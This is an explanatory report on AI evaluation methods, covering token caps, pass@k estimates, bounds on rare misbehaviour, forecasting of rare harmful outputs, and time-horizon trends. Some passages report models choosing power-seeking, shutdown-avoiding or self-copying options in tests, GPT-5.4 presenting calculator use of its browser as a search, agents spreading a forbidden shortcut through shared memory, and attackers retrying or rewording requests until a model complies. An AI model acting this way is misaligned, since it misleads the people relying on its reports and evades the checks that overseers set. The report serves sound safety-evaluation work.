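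Greater efficiency makes a low cap less restrictive, because a model that needs a quarter of the tokens can complete more tasks under it. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run under a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. A low cap therefore doesn't reduce measured success on tasks like these, and would do so again only if the evaluator added harder ones.

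Researchers disagree about whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. AISI says they do. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, found no consistent trend in the gain per token (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). It did find that scores at any given budget rise over time, and that newer models can use larger budgets before their scores level off. In the sweep by McFadyen and colleagues, the trend varied by benchmark. Newer models gained more per tenfold increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no such trend on the other benchmarks. Even if MIRI is right, a cap that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

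### When a larger budget does not help

Extra tokens help most when the agent can check its progress, for example by running code or trying an exploit. AISI attributes the flat HealthBench curves to the lack of any comparable check for a model giving medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the agent feedback on whether its answers were correct, and by 8.3 points when it did not. The higher figure applies only to users who have some way of recognising a correct answer.

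The effect of budget may also differ between attack and defence. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents' success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, a defensive test where the agent investigates an attack from the traces it left, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less money and using fewer tokens than some of its rivals. That is mainly a comparison between models, so it doesn't rule out that a given model would do better with a larger budget.

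An agent can also stop making progress before it runs out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to stop any run in which the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Even with oracle feedback, 31.0% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended this way and only 0.3% used up their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 21.0% ended in repetition and 13.2% hit the token cap. Raising the cap could therefore help a much larger share of runs on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-Bench Pro, which fits the growth rates in the first table.

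Other agents stop because they treat the task as finished. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their skills into efficient programs that handle large workloads, and it allows 5 million tokens per run. Some agents did much better when the researchers removed the cap, but agents had ended 39 of the 60 original runs voluntarily. One agent mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49, delivered 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. A larger cap would not have changed that result, although a scaffold that prompted the agent to check its work might have.

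More reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant material. A model might read that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by several statements about probabilities, and then have to count the fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and accuracy did not decline in this way on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

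Some of this effect may be reverse causation, since a model may give a longer answer because it is already confused. The DeepSeek result comes from sampling five answers to each question and sorting them by length. When the researchers instead asked DeepSeek R1 to reason for longer, the drop disappeared. On logic puzzles, o3-mini improved when told to reason more, but when it chose how long to reason, its longer answers were worse. The result for Opus 4 is more convincing because its accuracy fell under both methods.

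Three papers from 2026 report similar patterns. *Lost in the Noise* used the sorting method and found that longer reasoning on clean questions helped on two benchmarks and hurt on two. After the researchers added misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. *Thinking Long, but Short* describes accuracy rising with reasoning length, then falling as the output becomes repetitive, sometimes because the model abandons a correct answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between them.

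Most of these experiments concern reasoning before a single answer, whereas an agent uses most of its budget on many short calls with tool results in between. But the finding that agents later used only 27% of what their tools returned suggests that they also accumulate plenty of irrelevant text, so distraction probably affects at least some long runs.

A cumulative curve cannot show when a model makes its answer worse, because it credits each run with its best submission so far and therefore never falls. McFadyen and colleagues rescored their no-feedback runs by the first or last submission, which is closer to how people use an agent's answer. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

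### False plateaus

A curve can also go flat because a limit other than the token budget is ending the runs. Without compaction, the invented agent that re-reads its growing conversation on every call uses about 12 million tokens in 150 calls. If the scaffold also stops every run at 150 calls, the agent's success rate will be the same at 50 million tokens as at 12 million, even if it could have solved more tasks with more calls. An evaluator who looked only at the token axis would wrongly conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

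Limits like these are common. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of realistic hacking tasks, allows 150 steps for attacks on websites, 500 for attacks that move through an internal network, and two hours for any task. These limits may be sensible for comparing models without using much compute, but once runs reach them, raising the token budget further would make no difference.

Time limits can affect Terminal-Bench scores. Version 2.0 gave each task between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had resource limits too tight for a valid solution to finish. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an outside summary of Anthropic's test results, GPT-5.4 scored 75.3% with the repaired tasks and a four-hour limit, up from 68.3%. Those two figures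 don't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the repairs.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers improved how they set limits by first running the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than seemed necessary, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 still does occasionally. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its full set of leaderboard runs, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

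Hardware limits can also produce a false plateau. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the smallest allocation and the largest. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly reduced spurious crashes, but larger allocations let agents solve tasks they could not solve with less.

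The rule that stops repetitive runs may also distort the results. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ended nearly every failed run that had oracle feedback, so the flat curve there depends on the judge model's classification of those runs as repetitive. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. Faulty grading could also flatten the curve, because extra tokens won't help if the grader rejects a correct solution. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) cites an audit by the company Datacurve that found about a third of SWE-Bench Pro trials were wrongly graded. If many of those were correct solutions marked as failures, grading errors account for some of the apparent ceiling on the models' performance.

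### A checklist for a valid sweep

1. Set the top budget from the spending of the actor the test represents, and let every run continue to that budget unless it succeeds first. Calculate the results for lower budgets from the same runs. If real users would tell the agent that its budget is small, make some separate runs at that budget with the same warning.

2. Vary one limit at a time. Remove the turn and time limits or set them far above what the agent needs, and give it ample memory and processing power. A few trial runs with very generous settings will show whether any other limit still affects the scores.

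3. Record what ended each run: success, a voluntary stop, repetition, a crash or a particular limit. If many failed runs ended at the token cap, the curve may well rise further. If most ended at some other limit, treat a plateau as unproven.

4. Keep the scaffold, tools and compaction settings the same for every model, and state whether the budget counts all tokens or only output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that results at the same nominal budget are hard to compare when the methods for using it differ.

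5. Decide in advance whether a run's first, last or best submission counts, and whether the agent receives feedback. Count restarts as well. Some evaluators clear the context and start again when an agent reaches its turn limit, and *Glasseek* (2026) points out that this gives extra attempts only to the agents that overrun. Its remedy is a single turn budget covering all the restarts, published alongside the number of restarts and the share of runs that hit the limit.

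6. Make several runs per task, and make the same number at every budget. Five is a reasonable start, but AISI notes that some combinations of model and task give a precise estimate after a handful of runs while others need many more. Put any additional runs where the result is still uncertain.

7. Start the curve below the budget at which the model first succeeds, and use a logarithmic scale. Report the gain over the last doubling together with the number of runs responsible for it, so that readers can see when a trend depends on one late success.

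8. Read a sample of the failed runs before declaring a plateau. Check whether the agent was still making progress, whether it was going in circles, and whether the grader rejected a valid answer.

9. Publish reach and reliability at several budgets next to the overall success rate. A single score is enough when the curve is nearly flat at any reasonable level of spending, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in a note on measuring ability. If the curve is still rising at the cap, report the final score as a lower bound.

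## Adding up repeated attempts

A capability curve describes a single run, but an actor who can afford one run can often afford more. The attacker with $100,000 could make about 1,000 long runs and might need only one to work. Most evaluators can't run every task 1,000 times, so they have to estimate the result of many attempts from a handful.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A run then fails with probability 1 − p, and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, or pass@k, is

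pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 99.4% chance in 100.

An evaluator has to estimate this from n recorded runs, c of which succeeded. Putting c/n straight into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a standard estimator that avoids this bias. It counts all the possible sets of k runs from the n recorded ones, and finds the share that contain at least one success:

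estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 runs succeeded, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Using c/n directly would give 67%. The estimator works only if k is no larger than n, and it gets very noisy as k approaches n. When k equals n, the estimate is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

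### Benchmarks with the same average

The formula applies to one task at a time. On each of the three invented benchmarks below, an agent solves 2% of tasks on average with a single attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 4% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 2% | 32% | 49% |
| 100% on one task in 50, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

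Repeated attempts greatly increase the agent's success rate on the first benchmark. On the second, half the tasks are impossible for the agent, so its success rate can't exceed 50% however many attempts it makes. For a given average, pass@k is highest when all the tasks are equally hard. An evaluator who puts a benchmark's average score into the formula therefore gets an upper bound, and should instead calculate pass@k for each task and average the results. The first two benchmarks differ by only 8 points after 25 attempts per task, which may be too little to tell them apart, but by 38 points after 100.

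Differences in difficulty also explain a pattern that attracted attention in 2024. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a coding model of the time, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% with one attempt. Across most of the models and benchmarks in the study, success roughly followed a power law, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write as

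−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Once the model has solved most of the tasks, the left-hand side is close to the share still unsolved. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts that share by the same factor.

This is surprisingly slow, because on any single task with success rate p, the chance of no success after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slower overall decline to tasks with very low success rates. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so about 9% of tasks remain unsolved after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. The easy tasks are solved almost immediately, and nearly all the later gains come from tasks with p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional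 to p^(b − 1).

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a power law to a few dozen attempts and extending it to thousands works badly, sometimes predicting success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line all come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and the true power law may appear only with more attempts than were tested. The researchers' method instead fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual tasks, and directs more attempts to the hardest tasks. Its predictions were the most accurate of the methods compared when checked against 10,000 recorded attempts per task.

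But a beta distribution has no group of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero, so the method predicts that enough attempts will eventually solve every task. That prediction would be wrong for the second benchmark in the table, and real benchmarks can be similar. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. If a task has no recorded success, its extrapolated success rate is mostly an assumption.

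The same arithmetic applies when people repeat a forbidden request until a model complies. Kazdan and colleagues note that such attacks can approach a 100% success rate.

### Recognising the right answer

Even when one of the k attempts is correct, someone still has to identify it. In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model attempted school competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answer automatically, by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the answers. The method that improved most with the extra 9,900 attempts went from selecting the right answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

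Pass@k is a fair measure of how much repeated attempts help an attacker trying to break into a server, because the attacker finds out immediately whether an exploit works. It is a poor measure for someone seeking medical advice who has ten plausible answers and no way to choose between them.

In their budget sweep, McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of this kind of feedback by letting agents submit repeatedly within a run. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose above its first-submission level. The last column gives the number of submissions agents needed to reach 90% of that gain.

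| Benchmark | Average gain | Told if correct | Not told | Submissions (told / not told) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 | 5 / 14 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 3 / 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 | 13 / 12 |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. The questions have short answers, so an agent that learns it is wrong can easily try another, and some of the gain may come from little more than guessing. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success.

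Even the "not told" figures are too high for a user who can't recognise a correct answer, because they are based on each run's best submission. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, however, using a language model to choose among the submissions made up much of the difference on some benchmarks.

The formula for pass@k doesn't apply to these resubmissions, because the agent remembers its previous answers. It may learn from them or get stuck on one idea. The evaluator has to use separate runs to calculate the value of independent attempts.

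### Dividing 50 million tokens

Suppose an actor has a budget of 50 million tokens for a task, and a single run using all of them succeeds 40% of the time. The actor could instead make ten independent runs of 5 million tokens each. If each of these runs succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10.

| Success rate of a 5-million-token run | Ten such runs | One 50-million-token run |
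|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 40% |
| 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% |

The short runs need a success rate of only 5% each to match the long run's 40%. But on tasks that require many tokens, short runs may not reach even 5%. AISI found that The Last Ones required 30 million tokens. Judging by that figure, an attacker who split 50 million tokens across ten attempts would fail every time, because each attempt would have only 5 million.

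Variation between tasks also matters. If short runs succeed 5% of the time on average, but the rate is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the other half, ten short runs per task will solve only 33% of tasks, and the long run is the better choice.

McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison with real runs, averaging over six models. In each row of the next table, the single run has the same total budget as the ten runs combined.

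| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

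Splitting the budget across several runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where starting over loses little. It helped least on the other three, where the agent works in a persistent environment and must rebuild its files and its understanding of the problem in every run. On those three, ten runs outperformed a single run with the same total budget only near the top of the budget range.

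The HealthBench gain is the hardest to use in practice. An answer counts as a success if it scores above the median, and to get the gain, a user would have to pick the best of ten medical answers without the grader's checklist.

Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, although that comparison covered only 12 problems. Evaluators who want to know the most an actor could achieve should therefore test both a single run with the whole budget and several runs that share it. If they use the formula for recorded runs, they need at least ten runs per task, twice the number in most of the tests described so far.

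### What a clean record rules out

The same reasoning sets a limit on misbehaviour that an evaluator looked for and did not find. If an agent misbehaves in a share q of its runs, n runs will all come out clean with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1% per run. A deployment of 10,000 runs could therefore contain anywhere from zero to about 100 events and still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost roughly $300,000 at $10 per run, the average for AISI's hacking runs.

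*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes an event with a calculable true rate of 1 in 70 that did not occur in any of 256 trials, which happens by luck about 2.5% of the time. The formula above would have given an upper limit of 1.2%, below the true rate of 1.43%. A 95% limit can fail like this up to one time in 20. The paper used a wider interval, which extended to 1.48% and so just included the true rate. It also resampled the recorded results to see how much they vary, but this was useless here because resampling a set of zeros produces only zeros.

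The upper limit also depends on how the evaluator spreads the runs across tasks. Suppose the 300 runs consist of five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and whether the agent misbehaves depends almost entirely on the task. The evaluator then has closer to 60 independent observations than 300, and the upper limit is about 5%. One run on each of 300 tasks usually gives a better estimate of rare misbehaviour.

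These limits cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the evaluator checks for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the failures found so far to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a type of failure not yet recorded. Testing can stop when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The bound stays valid throughout the test, so the evaluator can check it after every run.

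### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

If a model has a 1 in 150 chance of giving a dangerous answer but happens not to give one, a count of dangerous answers can't distinguish it from a model that had no chance of giving one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour for each query in a small test set. They then use these probabilities to forecast the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

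In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 22,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 150. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −10 and −5, so ten times as many queries halved the logarithm. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be −2.5 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and −1.25 for the riskiest of 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of 8% and 29%, far higher than that of any query in the test.

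Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend the line to make a forecast. They tested the method on queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

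In a second experiment, closer to agent misbehaviour, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for a wide range of jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when an evaluator most needs a forecast. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behaviour in open-ended work.

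Later tests have been mixed. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts flagged as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60. They show that this kind of error is likely when deployment includes a rare and risky type of input that the test set lacks, because extrapolating from the safer prompts cannot predict what happens on the missing ones. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100.

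Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had better results. Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They sampled from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. Estimates from 30% of their queries closely predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, which simulated deployment. However, the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, divided at random, so nearly every query in the 70% had close relatives in the 30%, and the test avoided the problem that Schwarzer and Niekum identified.

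Applying either method to agents would be expensive. The probability that a long run includes misbehaviour depends on thousands of choices and tool results, so the evaluator would probably have to repeat each task many times. At $10 a run, 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million.

Developers can also replay real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with one OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the next model write a new one. They used the new replies to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Across several releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the predictions were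 no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to unrealistic simulation of the model's surroundings, not to changes in what users asked. This is a concern for agent tests, which depend on their surroundings far more than chats do. In a later experiment with coding agents, OpenAI made simulated tool results much more realistic, but the method still generates only the next response to a recorded history. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

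### Shared memory and adaptive attackers

Most of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that deployment resembles the test. Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that reflect on earlier failures or use error messages to repair their code between attempts, because their chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Runs are independent only if nothing carries over between them. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged millions of messages, so their runs were far from independent.

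Shared memory can make a rare event common. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance per run of discovering a forbidden shortcut. A test of 300 isolated runs will come out clean 94% of the time, and 10,000 isolated runs in deployment will contain about two events. Now suppose the deployed agents share a file of tips, and every agent that reads about the shortcut uses it. Once one agent records it, all later runs will contain misbehaviour. On average, about 5,700 of the 10,000 runs will be affected, far more than the 100 that the clean test seemed to allow. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving test agents the same shared memory as deployed ones and treating each group of agents that shares a memory as a single observation.

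A random sample of requests represents ordinary users reasonably well, but not attackers, who will keep changing a request until something works. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate rose from 1 in 200 billion for the original wording to about 1 in 700 for the worst of 25 alternatives. If one wording in 1,000 reliably makes an agent break a rule, a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it on every run.

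Ordinary deployments can also become different from the test, for example when users find new uses for a model or a company gives its agents longer jobs. A limit based on 300 clean runs of 5 million tokens is not reliable for runs of 50 million.

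## How the token limit changes time-horizon estimates

A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, depends on the token cap as well as the model. Raising the cap can lengthen the same model's horizon and make a series of models appear to improve faster.

### From human working time to a horizon

METR developed the standard method for estimating time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers rated each one by the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the times themselves.

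Each agent then made about eight attempts at every task. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which that chance is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β).

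Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A slope (β) of 0.86 gives a factor of five, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The same agent succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

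An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates on individual tasks near the horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed group, whereas a larger token budget per attempt could also help with the consistent failures if the token limit caused them.

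### How a cap distorts the fit

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on equal numbers of tasks at four lengths. The token limit stops half of the otherwise successful runs on the 4-hour tasks and all of them on the 16-hour tasks. The figures are invented. The last two rows come from fitting the logistic curve to each column.

| Human time | Success with no cap | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|
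| 15 minutes | 92% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 0% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 4 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 48 minutes | About 45 minutes |

The cap more than halves the 50% horizon but hardly changes the 80% horizon, because the agent still has enough tokens for the short tasks it does reliably. An 80% horizon falls sharply only when the cap cuts off tasks the agent would otherwise usually complete.

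The two horizons are also not fully independent. One of the method's main authors at METR points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The author recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

The cap in the table would not lower the time-horizon estimate for a weaker agent that never succeeds on tasks longer than an hour, so an evaluator who tested the two agents a year apart would underestimate the progress between them.

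### AISI's horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task when it first tracked horizons on its short hacking tests. It knew that this understated what the models could do, but without the cap they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Under the cap, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

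AISI later measured how the tokens needed for a task rise with its length. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed to succeed. The data came from 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the hacking tasks. The minimum followed a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

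A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Because this pattern appears even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI argues that the work itself requires the tokens and that agents' inefficiency does not fully explain the pattern.

Individual tasks can fall far from the fitted line. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. The fitted exponent implies a much smaller increase between an hour and a week, with a 40-hour task needing 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's longest hacking tasks with under 2.5 million tokens each also departs from the line. AISI accepts that the minimum number of tokens needed may fall as models improve, so an evaluator should use the relation to plan a budget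 and then check how many runs reached the cap.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

For example, two models released a year apart might have horizons of 15 minutes and 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens. That is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. A trend 60% steeper at 50 million tokens would mean 4.8 doublings, or one every two and a half months. If the newer model's horizon were 14 hours at that budget, the older model's would be about 30 minutes. The larger budget would therefore have doubled the older model's horizon and multiplied the newer model's by seven.

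The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours when it published the earlier trend, so 14 hours is probably longer than any task the agents attempted. AISI obtained a finite estimate by using a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values when an agent rarely fails, but the size of the penalty can affect the result. AISI also counted late successes as failures when calculating the low-cap horizons, which may make those horizons slightly too short.

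Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people seem to affect the time-horizon trend less than a fixed token cap does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain times, failed human attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look longer raises old and new models' horizons together, whereas a fixed token cap holds back newer models more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

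### Why 20 times the tokens bought 7 times the horizon

AISI's two results seem to conflict. The frontier time horizon rose only sevenfold when the token cap was raised 20-fold. If the tokens needed rise no faster than human time, the higher cap should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. If they rise as human time to the power of 0.7, the tasks could be about 70 times as long.

The power law describes the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded, whereas the 80% horizon depends on how reliably one model succeeds. Suppose the first cap gives a model just enough tokens for one-hour tasks, and the model lacks a necessary skill on 5% of one-hour tasks, 20% of 7-hour tasks and 40% of 20-hour tasks. It succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks but runs out of tokens on anything longer, so its 80% horizon is one hour. With 20 times the tokens, it has enough for 20-hour tasks, but it succeeds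 on 80% of 7-hour tasks and only 60% of 20-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 7 hours.

Variation in token use widens the gap because a single quick run sets a task's minimum, but a model needs enough tokens for many of its slower runs too if it is to succeed 80% of the time. Tasks that no agent solved have no minimum, so the data leave out long tasks that would have needed far more tokens. This probably makes the estimated exponent too low.

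Both results help in choosing a token cap. The successful run that used the fewest tokens shows the smallest budget at which a task is worth attempting. Supporting a claim that a model fails on tasks of that length requires a considerably larger budget.

### METR's budgets

Kwa and colleagues did not expect the token limit to affect their estimates. According to a July 2026 METR note on measuring agents, they had set limits high enough for success rates to plateau. If so, extra tokens would have raised those rates very little.

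That was plausible for the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 of them the agent had given up or submitted an answer too early. A larger budget would not have helped in those runs, because the agent stopped on its own. But later models can use larger budgets, so their performance might not plateau within the same limits.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new mix of tasks. That is a reduction of about a fifth, whereas AISI's 60% steeper trend implies a reduction of more than a third. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the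 rest.

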